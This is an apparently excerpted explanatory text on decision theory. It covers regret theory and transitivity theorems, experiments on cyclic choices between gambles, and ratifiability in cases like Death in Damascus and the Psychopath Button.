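Let the utilities of 0, 4, 8 and 18 be 0, 4, 7 and 12, and let Q(x) = x³. In each comparison, the winner has the largest utility gap in its favour. The safer bet beats the long shot by 65.4, mainly because of the gap of 7 in state 2. The long shot beats the sure sum by 108.8 because of the gap of 8 in state 1. The sure sum beats the safer bet by 9.4 because of the gap of 4 in state 3.

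These calculations show that the theory can fit all three patterns, but they use utilities and a Q picked for the purpose. A rival explanation for preference reversal is that people don't set selling prices the same way they choose between bets. If so, the seller may not value the price exactly as much as the bet, and the cycle disappears.

### Transitive regret is expected utility

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, proved that if preferences depend on regret and are transitive, they are the preferences of an expected utility maximizer. Any way of weighing regrets that explains violations of expected utility must therefore produce cycles.

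The theorem covers far more than the formula with Q. It assumes a continuous regret function ψ(x, y) that equals zero when x = y, rises with x, what the agent gets, and falls with y, what it missed. To compare X with Y, the agent lists the value of ψ in every state along with that state's probability, which gives a regret lottery. A continuous function V turns this list into one number, and the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when that number is at least zero. V could take an average, give special weight to the worst regret, or distort the probabilities.

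The preferences must also be complete and transitive, and meet two further conditions:

- Continuity: a small change to a gamble doesn't make a preference jump.
- Monotonicity: a gamble that pays at least as much in every state, and more in some, is better.

These conditions have to hold for all gambles with finitely many outcomes in some range of payoffs, so the theorem doesn't imply that a regret-averse agent has cyclic preferences on every menu. An agent with a power of 1.5 has cyclic preferences among F, G and H but not in the three-act table.

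The proof starts from gambles like those three, where each comes from the one before by shifting every payoff to the next state. The regret lotteries for F against G, G against H, and H against F therefore all have the same values with the same probabilities. An agent that prefers F to G must then prefer G to H and H to F, whatever V is. Transitivity rules out this cycle and its reverse, so the agent must be indifferent among all three. The same reasoning works for any rearrangement of payoffs over equally likely states, because repeating the rearrangement eventually restores the original gamble. States with unequal probabilities can be split into equally likely parts, either exactly or approximately, so a transitive agent must be indifferent between any two gambles that give the same payoffs with the same probabilities.

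In the version where the agent averages ψ and ψ(y, x) = −ψ(x, y), the rest takes two lines. Indifference among the three arrangements of any payoffs x, y and z means that

ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z)

For a fixed payoff z, let u(x) = ψ(x, z). Then ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), and averaging this gives the difference between two expected utilities. Regret aversion requires the left side of the equation to be strictly greater than the right, so a regret-averse agent of this kind always has cyclic preferences over some set of options.

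For a general V, the same conclusion follows from the fact that states where both gambles pay the same contribute no regret. Suppose the agent gets the gamble it chose if a coin lands heads and a fixed gamble r if it lands tails. Since it gets r after tails whichever gamble it chose, replacing r with another gamble can't change its preference. Now suppose it prefers X to Y in this situation. Replacing r with X shows that it prefers X to an even mixture of X and Y, and replacing r with Y shows that it prefers the mixture to Y. By transitivity, it prefers X to Y outright. This is the core of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which together with the other conditions yields expected utility.

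Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, pointed out that the first step of the published proof left completeness out of its statement. They let V equal −1 for every regret lottery, so the agent never weakly prefers anything to anything. These preferences are vacuously transitive and continuous, but the agent isn't indifferent between gambles with the same odds. Bikhchandani and Segal, in *Errata*, restored the missing conditions, which the main theorem already included.

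The errata also address the 2011 paper's definition of continuity, which counts two gambles as close if their odds are close, even if they pay out in different states. This definition assumes that gambles with the same odds are interchangeable, which regret theory denies. Bikhchandani and Segal (2024), in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence*, therefore used a weaker definition to prove the theorem's first step without assuming it, so the theorem still holds. Under the weaker definition, two gambles are close only if they are unlikely to differ by much in the state that occurs.

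These cycles depend on the agent comparing outcomes state by state. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, consider a gambler who plays roulette instead of craps and loses. He probably never saw the dice, so he has no craps result to compare with his loss. He may instead regret passing up the craps game as a whole. This kind of regret can be transitive without reducing to expected utility. For example, it is compatible with every preference that satisfies betweenness, the condition that a random mixture of two gambles ranks between them. The paper also includes a case in which this kind of regret is intransitive.

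### How widespread the cycles are

When the agent averages its regrets, a single cycle implies cycles near every gamble, again because Q(0) = 0. Suppose F, G and H all pay the same fixed amount with probability 0.97, and their original payoffs occur in three other states with probability 0.01 each. The common state contributes nothing to the average regret, so the cycle remains even though the gambles now differ only 3% of the time. Bikhchandani and Segal use this construction to show that cycles exist among gambles arbitrarily close to any given gamble. They also prove that cycles exist among gambles arbitrarily far apart.

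Bikhchandani and Segal doubt that people's preferences are like this. A person may feel that the difference between 8 and 0 matters while the differences between 8 and 4 and between 4 and 0 hardly register. This is harder to believe of 8,000, 4,000 and 0. If differences are cubed and utility equals money, the large difference counts for four times as much as the two smaller ones combined, at either scale. Bikhchandani and Segal expect this ratio to fall as the stakes rise. They construct models with a non-linear V in which preferences cycle among similar gambles but not among gambles that are far apart, and others in which preferences cycle among distant gambles but not similar ones. A cycle over small sums in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence about how the same person would choose a pension or an insurance policy.

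### Menus of three or more

The original formula compares only two options at a time, so if its rankings form a cycle, it doesn't determine what to choose from all three. A simple extension adds up each option's scores against all the others. In the three-act table, this gives A 11 − 62 = −51, B 11 − 11 = 0, and C 62 − 11 = 51, so the agent chooses C. But someone could manipulate this rule by adding options that nobody would take. If we add five near-copies of C that pay 3.99 in every state, B beats each copy by about 11.5, which raises its total to about 58, while C gains almost nothing from beating the copies. The agent now chooses B, although C is better than every new option in every state.

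Quiggin (1994), in *Regret Theory with General Choice Sets*, showed that a simple requirement of non-manipulability is enough to fix the form of the theory for larger menus. Adding an option that is worse than an existing one in every state must not affect the choice. The agent then has to measure each option's regret from the best payoff available in each state, as minimax regret does, and average the weighted regrets. With the cube, the three-act table gives these totals:

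| Option | Regrets | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 4 | 72 |
| B | 3, 0, 2 | 35 |
| C | 1, 3, 0 | 28 |

The agent chooses C from the full menu, and adding near-copies of C can't change this because they never raise the best payoff in any state. On menus of two, the rule ranks the options as the original formula does, so the pairwise cycle remains. The agent also violates contraction consistency, since it chooses C from the full menu but B from {B, C}.

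Other extensions also let the menu influence how the agent compares two options. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* drops transitivity from a set of axioms much like Savage's, strengthens some of the others, and extends the axioms to larger menus by making each pairwise preference depend on what else is available. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, proposed another generalization and argued that an agent who follows it can't be money-pumped into bankruptcy.

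Peter Fishburn approached the problem through a more general theory, skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, which he also introduced in 1982. It assigns a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries p and q, and the agent prefers p to q when this number is positive. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p). "Bilinear" means that the score of a random mixture is the weighted average of the scores of its parts, on either side of the comparison. As *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) explains, φ is therefore fixed by its values for sure outcomes:

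φ(p, q) = Σ p(x) · q(y) · φ(x, y)

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes x and y. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). In general, SSB utility requires neither transitivity nor the independence axiom.

Setting φ(x, y) equal to Q(u(x) − u(y)) gives regret theory for gambles with separate draws, the method used above to compare the 5 million and 1 million tickets. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) notes that the two theories coincide in this setting. Separate draws can remove a cycle. If A, B and C were independent lotteries with the same odds as in the three-act table, the comparisons with C would not change, because C always pays 4. But B, which already beat C, would now also beat A, because B might pay 7 when A pays 0.

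Fishburn showed in 1984 that even when the preferences cycle, an agent who may randomize over a finite menu always has some mixture that nothing else beats. The result follows from applying the minimax theorem to a game in which two players each pick an option and the loser pays the winner the score for that pair. The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee a profit on average. By the theorem, each player then has a mixture that at least breaks even on average against every option and every other mixture, which means that none of them beats it.

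For the three-act table with shared states, let a, b and c be the probabilities that the mixture gives to A, B and C. Its scores are:

- against A: 62c − 11b
- against B: 11a − 11c
- against C: 11b − 62a

The only probabilities that keep all three scores from being negative are 11/84 for A, 62/84 for B and 11/84 for C, which make every score zero. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the highest probability because the margin between C and A is the largest, even though B wins and loses only by small margins.

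Economists still use the theory in settings where lotteries are a normal way to decide. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) applies it to the random assignment of objects to people. The paper proves that a market in which people buy chances of receiving each object has an equilibrium for every set of SSB preferences, including cyclic ones.

For a single agent, the mixture is unbeaten only until the draw takes place. The draw selects B about 74% of the time, and the agent prefers A to B, so it has a reason to switch if it may choose again. The same is true if the draw selects A or C.

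## Experiments on whether people's choices cycle

Regret theory predicts the direction of a cycle as well as its existence. The long shot, the safer bet and the sure sum described above pay 18, 0, 0; 8, 8, 0; and 4, 4, 4 in three states. A person's pairwise choices among them can cycle in two ways. In the regret cycle, she takes the safer bet over the long shot, the sure sum over the safer bet, and the long shot over the sure sum. The opposite cycle reverses all three choices.

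Regret aversion allows the regret cycle and rules out the opposite one. If we treat the payoffs as utilities, the advantages that the opposite cycle would need add up to Q(18 − 8) + Q(8 − 4) − Q(18 − 4) in state 1, which is negative under regret aversion. The sum in state 2 is Q(4) + Q(4) − Q(8), also negative, and the sum in state 3 is zero. The total is therefore negative, so at least one of the three choices must go the other way. Early experimenters therefore looked for an excess of regret cycles, assuming that carelessness alone would produce both kinds equally often.

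### The first experiments

In 1989 Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden argued that preference reversal is a regret cycle. Other economists attributed it to the way experimenters asked for selling prices. In the usual procedure, a participant names the lowest price she would accept for a gamble, and a random draw produces an offer. She sells if the offer is at least as high as her price, and otherwise plays the gamble. An expected utility maximizer does best by naming what the gamble is worth to her, but this may not be true of someone who violates the independence axiom.

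Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, removed the prices and asked only for choices between pairs of gambles. Cycles still appeared, mostly in the predicted direction. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, reproduce the results for one set of three gambles. Of 200 participants, 46 made the regret cycle and nobody made the opposite one.

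### Splitting an event in two

The tables in these experiments listed the safer bet's prize under two separate events when participants compared it with the long shot, but merged those events into one when they compared it with the sure sum. This was a flaw because people tend to give an outcome more weight when its event appears as two, an effect called event-splitting. The safer bet would then look better against the long shot than against the sure sum, which is what a regret cycle requires.

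Birnbaum and Schmidt show that this could account for a whole cycle. They took the set with the highest rate of cycles in the 1991 experiment, 28%, and valued each gamble as the table displayed it. They used a model called TAX, which scores each gamble separately but is sensitive to splitting:

| Choice | Values under TAX | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot (10, 3, 3) or safer bet (7.5, 7.5, 1) | 4.33 and 5.33 | Safer bet |
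| Safer bet (7.5, 1) or sure sum (5, 5) | 3.79 and 5.00 | Sure sum |
| Sure sum (5, 5) or long shot (10, 3) | 5.00 and 5.01 | Long shot |

This is a regret cycle without any regret. The safer bet's value drops from 5.33 to 3.79 only because the display changes.

*Non-transitive Choice* (Humphrey, 1998) describes an experiment by Starmer and Sugden, published in 1998, that tested the explanation. One group saw the original tables, and another saw tables that split every payoff in the same way throughout. With prizes of £18, £8 and £4, 12.2% of the first group showed the regret cycle and 2.2% showed the opposite one. In the second group the figures were 11.1% and 3.3%, so removing the uneven splitting made little difference. A third group saw each gamble as a strip, divided only where its own payoff changed. This made it harder to compare payoffs state by state, and regret cycles were less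 common.

Humphrey noticed a weakness in the comparison. The first two groups faced an identical choice between the long shot and the safer bet, yet significantly fewer people in the second group took the safer bet. The groups apparently differed in their attitudes to risk, which could have hidden an effect of splitting. He therefore gave every version to the same 80 people, mostly students at the University of Nottingham, and showed all the gambles as strips. The table gives the percentage who made the regret cycle, followed by the percentage who made the opposite one:

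| Prizes | Safer bet split in one choice only | Split in both | Never split |
|---|---|---|---|
| £18, £8, £4 | 13.8 / 2.5 | 16.3 / 0 | 8.8 / 1.3 |
| £31.50, £14, £7 | 17.5 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 | 11.3 / 0 |
| £32, £15, £12.50 | 17.5 / 2.5 | 7.5 / 0 | 10.0 / 2.5 |

Regret cycles were significantly more common in eight of the nine cases. In the second and third rows, uneven splitting may have added some cycles, but many remained without it. Certainty didn't cause the cycles either, since the £12.50 in the third row came with only a 70% chance. Higher prizes didn't reduce the overall rate of cycles, and neither did repetition in the two sets that Humphrey presented twice.

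He was less sure that regret was the cause. A participant who turned down a gamble usually never found out what it would have paid, so she had little regret to anticipate.

### Cycles from random error

People with transitive preferences can also produce an excess of regret cycles if they sometimes choose by mistake. Suppose someone likes the sure sum best and the long shot least, but makes a mistake in 10% of her choices. She completes the regret cycle if her only mistake is to take the long shot over the sure sum, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The opposite cycle takes two mistakes and has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. Error alone therefore makes the regret cycle nine times as common as the opposite cycle, which is roughly the imbalance the experiments found.

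Exactly half of the 200 participants in the experiment by Loomes and colleagues made the choices this person would make without mistakes. The results don't show whether anyone truly had cyclic preferences. Birnbaum and Schmidt fitted them perfectly by assuming that 23% of people did, and almost as well by assuming that nobody did and that the error rates on the three choices were 1%, 9% and 31%.

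Asking each question twice lets researchers distinguish true cycles from those caused by error. If a person's preference stays the same and she errs with probability e, she gives two different answers with probability 2e(1 − e). Researchers can therefore estimate the error rate from the proportion of people who switch, without assuming that preferences are transitive. True cycles should also reappear the second time, while most accidental ones should not.

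Birnbaum and Schmidt tried this with 314 students in California and 103 in Hannover, splitting every gamble in the same way. In California, 8% made the regret cycle the first time and 7% the second, but only two people made it both times. The opposite cycle was about as common, and four people repeated it. A model in which everyone was transitive fitted these data. In Hannover, an estimated 7% of people had cyclic preferences for one set of gambles and 2% for another. These shares were small but significantly above zero.

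These results weaken the case for regret more than event-splitting did, because even the asymmetry disappeared. The incentives were weaker than Humphrey's, however. He paid every participant according to one of their choices, whereas only ten of the Californians played for money and the students in Hannover received a flat fee.

### Preferences that change from day to day

People may also answer differently because their preferences change. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her rankings of places A, B and C by distance are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over the term, she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. The totals look cyclic, although she follows a transitive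 ranking every day.

Such changes can explain only some patterns of choice. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the proportions of choices for A over B, B over C and C over A can't add up to more than 2. The academic's proportions add up to exactly 2. If someone chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and C over A 30% of the time, her proportions would add up to 2.1, which exceeds the limit even though her majority choices are transitive.

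Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test, known as the triangle inequality, to 107 sets of group data, including results from Loomes and colleagues, from Starmer and Sugden, and from Humphrey. Only 12 sets broke the limit, and four of those violations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. But a group can pass the test even if some of its members' choices cycle. In the top left cell of Humphrey's table, 11 of the 80 participants made the regret cycle and two made the opposite one, yet the three proportions add up to about 1.78, which is within the limit.

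Data on individuals are more informative. Regenwetter and colleagues asked 18 students to choose between each pair of gambles in three sets of five, and repeated each choice 20 times. Of the 54 resulting tests, two showed a significant violation of transitivity, both from the same person. But the gambles were modeled on a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky and weren't designed to trigger regret.

### Gambles made to measure

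All these experiments gave everyone the same gambles. If cycles appear only when the payoffs suit a person's utilities, most participants may have seen gambles that would not produce them. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013) measured the utilities of 54 students in Rotterdam and used them to choose each student's gambles. They also measured each student's regret function to check whether it predicted who would cycle.

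They first built a sequence of payoffs equally spaced in utility. Participants compared two gambles. One offered a 1/3 chance of €20 and a 2/3 chance of €16, and the other offered a 1/3 chance of a larger sum and a 2/3 chance of €11. A computer adjusted the larger sum until the two gambles were equally attractive, so that the increase from €20 made up for the drop from €16 to €11. The computer then replaced €20 with the new sum and repeated the procedure to find the next payoff. Each increase made up for the same drop, so all the increases were equal in utility. On average, the payoffs were €20, €33, €45, €60, €75 and €90.

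The second part measured Q. Participants chose between two gambles, one better by a single step with probability p and the other better by an adjustable amount the rest of the time. At p = 3/4, the adjustable advantage has to count for three times as much as one step to balance the gambles. If Q were linear, that advantage would have to be three steps long, which means raising €20 to about €60. On average, raising it to about €43 was enough, so an advantage of less than two steps counted as much as three single steps, as regret aversion implies. By this measure, 35 of the 50 participants in the analysis were regret averse.

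The third part used each person's ladder to construct 14 sets of three gambles. Here is one of them, with payoffs in steps above €20 and equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 10, so expected utility ranks all three gambles equally. In every comparison around the cycle, one gamble is better by two steps in one state and worse by one step in each of the others. Anyone for whom Q(2) is greater than 2Q(1) should therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Even slight regret aversion is enough to produce this cycle, unlike in the three-act table.

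Depending on the set, between 5.6% and 18.6% of participants made a cycle of either kind, fewer than the 25% expected if people chose at random. Averaged over the 14 sets, about 4% made the predicted cycle and 6.5% made the opposite one. People with a more convex Q made slightly fewer of the predicted cycles, although regret theory predicts they would make more. The predicted relationship did appear among the ten people whose Q was clearly not linear, but none of them cycled in more than three of the 14 sets.

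Regret theory predicted 49.6% of the individual choices, no better than guessing, while prospect theory predicted 55.9%. Prospect theory values each gamble separately and lets the weight of a payoff depend on its rank within that gamble, so it never produces cycles. It can also explain the apparent regret aversion in the second part of the experiment as a distorted view of probability. If people treat a 75% chance as though it were about 64%, an improvement to €43 is enough to balance the other gamble.

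Baillon and colleagues point out that they measured regret with two-payoff gambles but tested it with three-payoff ones, which are harder to evaluate. The choices were also noisy, since participants gave the same answer to a repeated question only 73% of the time in the last part. Both problems also applied to the test of prospect theory, which still did better.

### Choosing the likelier winner

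A later experiment found far more cycles while looking for the opposite kind. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, started from a mathematical paradox about independent gambles. Suppose each of these payoffs has a probability of 1/3:

- Safer bet: 15, 15, 3
- Sure sum: 10, 10, 10
- Long shot: 27, 5, 5

The safer bet has a 2/3 chance of paying more than the sure sum, the sure sum has a 2/3 chance of paying more than the long shot, and the long shot has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the safer bet. If someone always picks the option more likely to pay more, their choices will cycle in the opposite direction.

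Butler and Pogrebna gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of gambles, each shown twice, and later paid everyone for one of their choices. Participants cycled about 26% of the time, excluding a control set in the style of earlier experiments. With the gambles above, 59 people made the regret cycle in the first round and nobody made the opposite one. In the second round, 26 of the 59 repeated it. Participants who answered more consistently also cycled more often, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

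Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated questions to estimate error rates. He concluded that 51% of participants truly had the regret cycle in this set, and 34% and 38% in two others. The average across all 11 sets was 18%. He rejected the likelier-winner rule, which couldn't explain these cycles or many of the transitive patterns.

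The 51% estimate is less secure than the other two. Birnbaum's model assumes that true preferences stay the same, but participants ranked the three gambles between rounds, which forced them into a transitive order. Afterwards, 33 people abandoned the regret cycle and only 13 adopted it. The cycles also depended on the payoffs. When Butler and Pogrebna changed the payoffs to 15, 15, 5 for the safer bet and 30, 3, 3 for the long shot, the number of cycles over both rounds fell from 119 to 42 out of a possible 200.

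### Whether the correlation between gambles matters

These cycles run in the direction of regret, but regret theory has trouble explaining them. The gambles were independent, so any payoff of one could occur alongside any payoff of the other. Birnbaum examined a regret formula with power functions for utility and for Q. If the formula weights every pairing of payoffs by its probability, it can't produce the regret cycle that 59 people showed in one set. It can do so only if people compare payoffs in the order listed on the screen, that is, 15 with 27, 15 with 5, and 3 with 5. Either participants compared payoffs by column even though the columns had no meaning, or something other than regret caused the cycles.

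A more direct test is to change which payoffs occur together while keeping each gamble's odds the same. The gambles F, G and H from the previous section each pay 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and regret theory predicts that people prefer F to G, G to H and H to F. If an experimenter swaps the payoff arrangements of G and H, regret theory predicts the opposite cycle. Theories in which only the odds matter predict no change. Michael Birnbaum and Enrico Diecidue tested for this reversal, which they called "recycling", in 2015 and found very few people who cycled in either direction. Their participants also violated a condition called restricted branch independence, which regret theory and every other theory of its type imply.

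More recent work offers stronger evidence that real cycles exist, though not that correlation causes them. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) used decision times to distinguish real cycles from those caused by noise. People generally choose more slowly and less consistently when close to indifferent, so cycles caused by noise should include some slow choices. In one of two existing data sets, participants' majority choices were cyclic in about 20 of 95 possible cases, and every choice was fast in 54% of those cycles. In the other, the figures were 47 of 306 and 90%. A stricter analysis, which makes no assumption about the form of the noise and allows for changing preferences, also found a substantial number of true cycles in both data sets.

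In the most frequent cycles, participants repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then reversed these trades in one step by giving up a much better chance for a much larger prize. These cycles run in the same direction as the regret cycle and fit the idea that people give large differences more than proportional weight. But people would also choose this way if they neglected small differences between similar prizes, whether or not they thought about what the other gamble would have paid in the same state.

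That idea about large differences is the best-supported part of regret theory as a description of people. It predicts the direction of the clearest cycles. A minority of people show these cycles for nearly all the gambles tested, and perhaps half do for one set. The evidence is much weaker for the theory's distinctive claim that people compare outcomes state by state. When Baillon and colleagues fitted the full formula to individuals, it did no better than guessing.

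## Ratifiability as a test on choices

In Newcomb's problem, unlike in the experiments, an agent's choice is evidence about the state, which allows another kind of comparison. The agent supposes that it will choose a certain option, updates the probabilities of the states, and checks whether any alternative now has higher expected utility. If none does, the option is ratifiable. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced this test in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, the book in which he had set out evidential decision theory.

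### What Jeffrey wanted from the test

Jeffrey stated the test in words, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, put it into a formula. Let U(Y | X) be the expected utility of Y once the agent supposes that it will choose X:

U(Y | X) = Σ P(s | X) · u(Y, s)

Then X is ratifiable if U(X | X) ≥ U(Y | X) for every option Y on the menu.

U(X | X) equals V(X), the value EDT gives to X. But EDT compares V(X) with V(Y), which use different probabilities, whereas the ratifiability test evaluates every option using the probabilities conditional on X. An agent that chooses an unratifiable option therefore expects, as it chooses, that some particular alternative would have done better.

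In the game-show version of Newcomb's problem, suppose the contestant takes L. There is a 90% chance that the predictor guessed L, so L is worth $90 and M is worth $100. If she takes M instead, L is worth $10 and M is worth $20. Only M is ratifiable, although EDT favours L.

Jeffrey wanted this result. Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the option with the highest EDT value isn't always the right choice, but he hoped to keep causation out of his theory. The test would remove the wrong options and leave the rest of EDT in place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey conceded in 2004 that the test doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, also argued that the reasons for adopting the test appeal to causal relations, so a theory that includes it is no longer purely evidential.

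Skyrms makes a similar point about the formula. To apply it, someone must first separate the agent's options from the states that those options can't affect. Anyone who has done this can calculate CDT's expected utilities directly and doesn't need the test.

He also shows that EDT and CDT can favour different acts right up to the moment of action. A "nice demon" predicts which of two acts the agent will perform and rewards the agent if the prediction is correct, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The agent is certain that the demon predicts correctly. Both acts are ratifiable, and EDT always values them at 1 and 2, so it favours the second. But an agent that has settled on the first act is sure that the second would yield nothing, so CDT favours the first.

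For Skyrms, the test matters more as a link between individual decisions and game theory, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player has reason to abandon alone. Suppose an agent knows that it will receive some information, update its probabilities, and then maximize expected utility. It also knows which option it will choose after each possible result. Skyrms proves that this agent can already be certain that it will choose an option that is ratifiable now. Learning that it will choose X amounts to learning that it received one of the results that lead to X. Since X has the highest expected utility after each of those results, it also has the highest expected utility given that one of them occurred. In 1987, Robert Aumann used the same idea to derive a form of equilibrium from the players' common knowledge that they are all rational.

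If the choice gives no evidence about the state, the ratifiable options are those with the highest expected utility. In the three-act table, only C is ratifiable.

### Death in Damascus

Some decisions have no ratifiable option. Allan Gibbard and William Harper took the standard example from an old story about a man who tries to avoid an appointment with Death. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, uses a version in which Death is better at predicting one choice than the other. A traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is already waiting in the city he predicted. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0:

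| Option | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Damascus | 10 | 0 |

If the traveller goes to Aleppo, there is a 60% chance that Death is there. If he goes to Damascus, there is a 90% chance that Death is there. This gives the following expected utilities:

| Supposition | Utility of Aleppo | Utility of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| He goes to Aleppo | 4 | 6 |
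| He goes to Damascus | 9 | 1 |

Whichever city he supposes he will go to, the other looks better, so neither choice is ratifiable. EDT recommends Aleppo, because 4 is more than 1.

CDT's recommendation depends on what the traveller expects himself to do. Let a be the probability that he goes to Aleppo. Then:

U(Aleppo) = 4a + 9(1 − a) = 9 − 5a

U(Damascus) = 6a + 1(1 − a) = 1 + 5a

Aleppo is better if a is below 4/5, Damascus is better if a is above 4/5, and both are worth 5 if a is exactly 4/5. A traveller who starts at a = 1/2 values Aleppo at 6.5 and Damascus at 3.5, so Aleppo is the better choice. But if he then becomes sure that he is going to Aleppo, a rises above 4/5 and Damascus becomes better.

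Gallow is troubled that the traveller could have predicted this reversal. The traveller knew from the start that choosing Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there, yet under CDT that evidence gives him a reason to reconsider only after he decides. Gallow concludes that CDT leaves out relevant information.

### Letting deliberation settle

Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce offer a way for CDT to use that information. Before acting, the traveller should become slightly more confident that he will choose the option that currently looks better, recalculate both utilities, and repeat. Each step raises a when it is below 4/5 and lowers it when it is above, so his deliberation settles at a = 4/5. At that point he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city and has no reason to lean further towards one.

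This process ends with a set of probabilities for the traveller's own actions, which isn't yet a choice of city. Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory*, asks whether it answers a question about what to believe rather than what to do. The traveller may have no way to randomize, or may be penalized for randomizing. Podgorski notes that Joyce can reply that a decision is a kind of self-fulfilling belief about what one will do, so a partial belief of this kind would be a partial decision.

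The traveller may still regret his final act. As soon as he sees himself on the road to Aleppo, Damascus looks better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of the act, while Joyce thinks it doesn't.

Flipping a coin can be a ratifiable option if Death can't predict how it will land. In the symmetrical version of the story, Death is equally likely to be in either city if the traveller flips a fair coin, so neither city is better than letting the coin decide. However, Arif Ahmed pointed out in 2014 that flipping is no longer ratifiable if the coin costs anything. In Podgorski's version of his example, survival is worth 1,000, the coin costs 1, and Death is an extremely reliable predictor of any choice made without it. If the traveller buys the coin, each city is worth 500 and the coin is worth 499, so buying it is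 unratifiable. Going straight to either city is also unratifiable. Deliberation settles on an even split between the cities, without the coin.

Yet almost everyone who chooses a city without the coin dies, while half of those who buy the coin survive. A defender of CDT can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the payoffs favour a certain kind of chooser. That reply is harder to accept here because neither city is better than the coin in every state, whereas in Newcomb's problem M pays more than L whatever the predictor guessed.

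### The Psychopath Button

In 2007 Andy Egan argued that CDT gives bad advice in cases where an option is evidence that it will turn out badly. In his best-known example, pressing a button kills all psychopaths. The agent would like them dead, unless it is one itself. It is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press the button, and that refraining would show that it isn't one. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, assigns these utilities:

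| Option | Agent is a psychopath | Agent is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

If the agent thinks it has less than a 0.1 probability of being a psychopath, pressing has positive expected utility and CDT recommends it. But pressing is worth −90 if the agent supposes that it presses and 10 if it supposes that it refrains, while refraining is worth 0 either way. So neither option is ratifiable, although refraining seems clearly right.

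Wedgwood takes this as a reason to reject ratifiability as a requirement. If only ratifiable options are rational, the agent can't choose rationally, yet leaving the button alone isn't paradoxical. A more permissive version of the requirement, which Podgorski also considers, allows every option when none is ratifiable. This avoids the dilemma, but it treats pressing as no worse than refraining.

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, replies that Egan misapplies CDT by making the agent commit before it has processed all the available information. After further deliberation, the agent settles on a 90% probability of refraining and a 10% probability of pressing. It then thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as refraining. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents*, accepts this result and adds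 that a rational agent about to press could not still be confident that it wasn't a psychopath.

The reply shows that CDT doesn't simply recommend pressing. It doesn't support Egan's intuition either, because if pressing were plainly wrong, the agent should be sure that she will refrain. Ahmed asks how an agent could be 90% confident of doing one thing while indifferent between that and the alternative. Schwarz compares the agent to someone who has resolved to take one of two equally good options, and who can be confident of what she will do without thinking it better. He also suggests that when reason can't settle the matter, some process below conscious deliberation selects the act.

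### Shrinking menus and an invented cycle

On its own, the ratifiability test satisfies contraction consistency. It compares an option with each alternative separately, so an option that passes every comparison on a large menu also passes the comparisons that remain on a smaller one. Removing other options doesn't change the probabilities in the test, because supposing that the agent chooses the option being tested already rules the others out.

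The drawback is that a menu may have no ratifiable options, so pairwise verdicts can form a cycle without violating the principle. Suppose that only A is ratifiable on {A, B}, only B on {B, C}, and only C on {A, C}. On the full menu, A fails against C, B fails against A, and C fails against B. No option is ratifiable there, so the agent may not choose anything from the full menu that is ruled out on a smaller one.

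A usable rule must also specify what to choose when no option is ratifiable and when several are. Egan considered but later rejected a two-step rule under which the agent chooses the ratifiable option with the highest EDT value or, if none is ratifiable, the option with the highest EDT value overall. This rule gives the correct answer in the Psychopath Button because refraining has an EDT value of 0 and pressing has one of −90. An agent following it also buys the coin in Ahmed's case.

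However, the rule can produce cycles even when every menu contains a ratifiable option. Here is an invented example with a perfect predictor:

| Option | x predicted | y predicted | z predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| y | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 11 | 1 |

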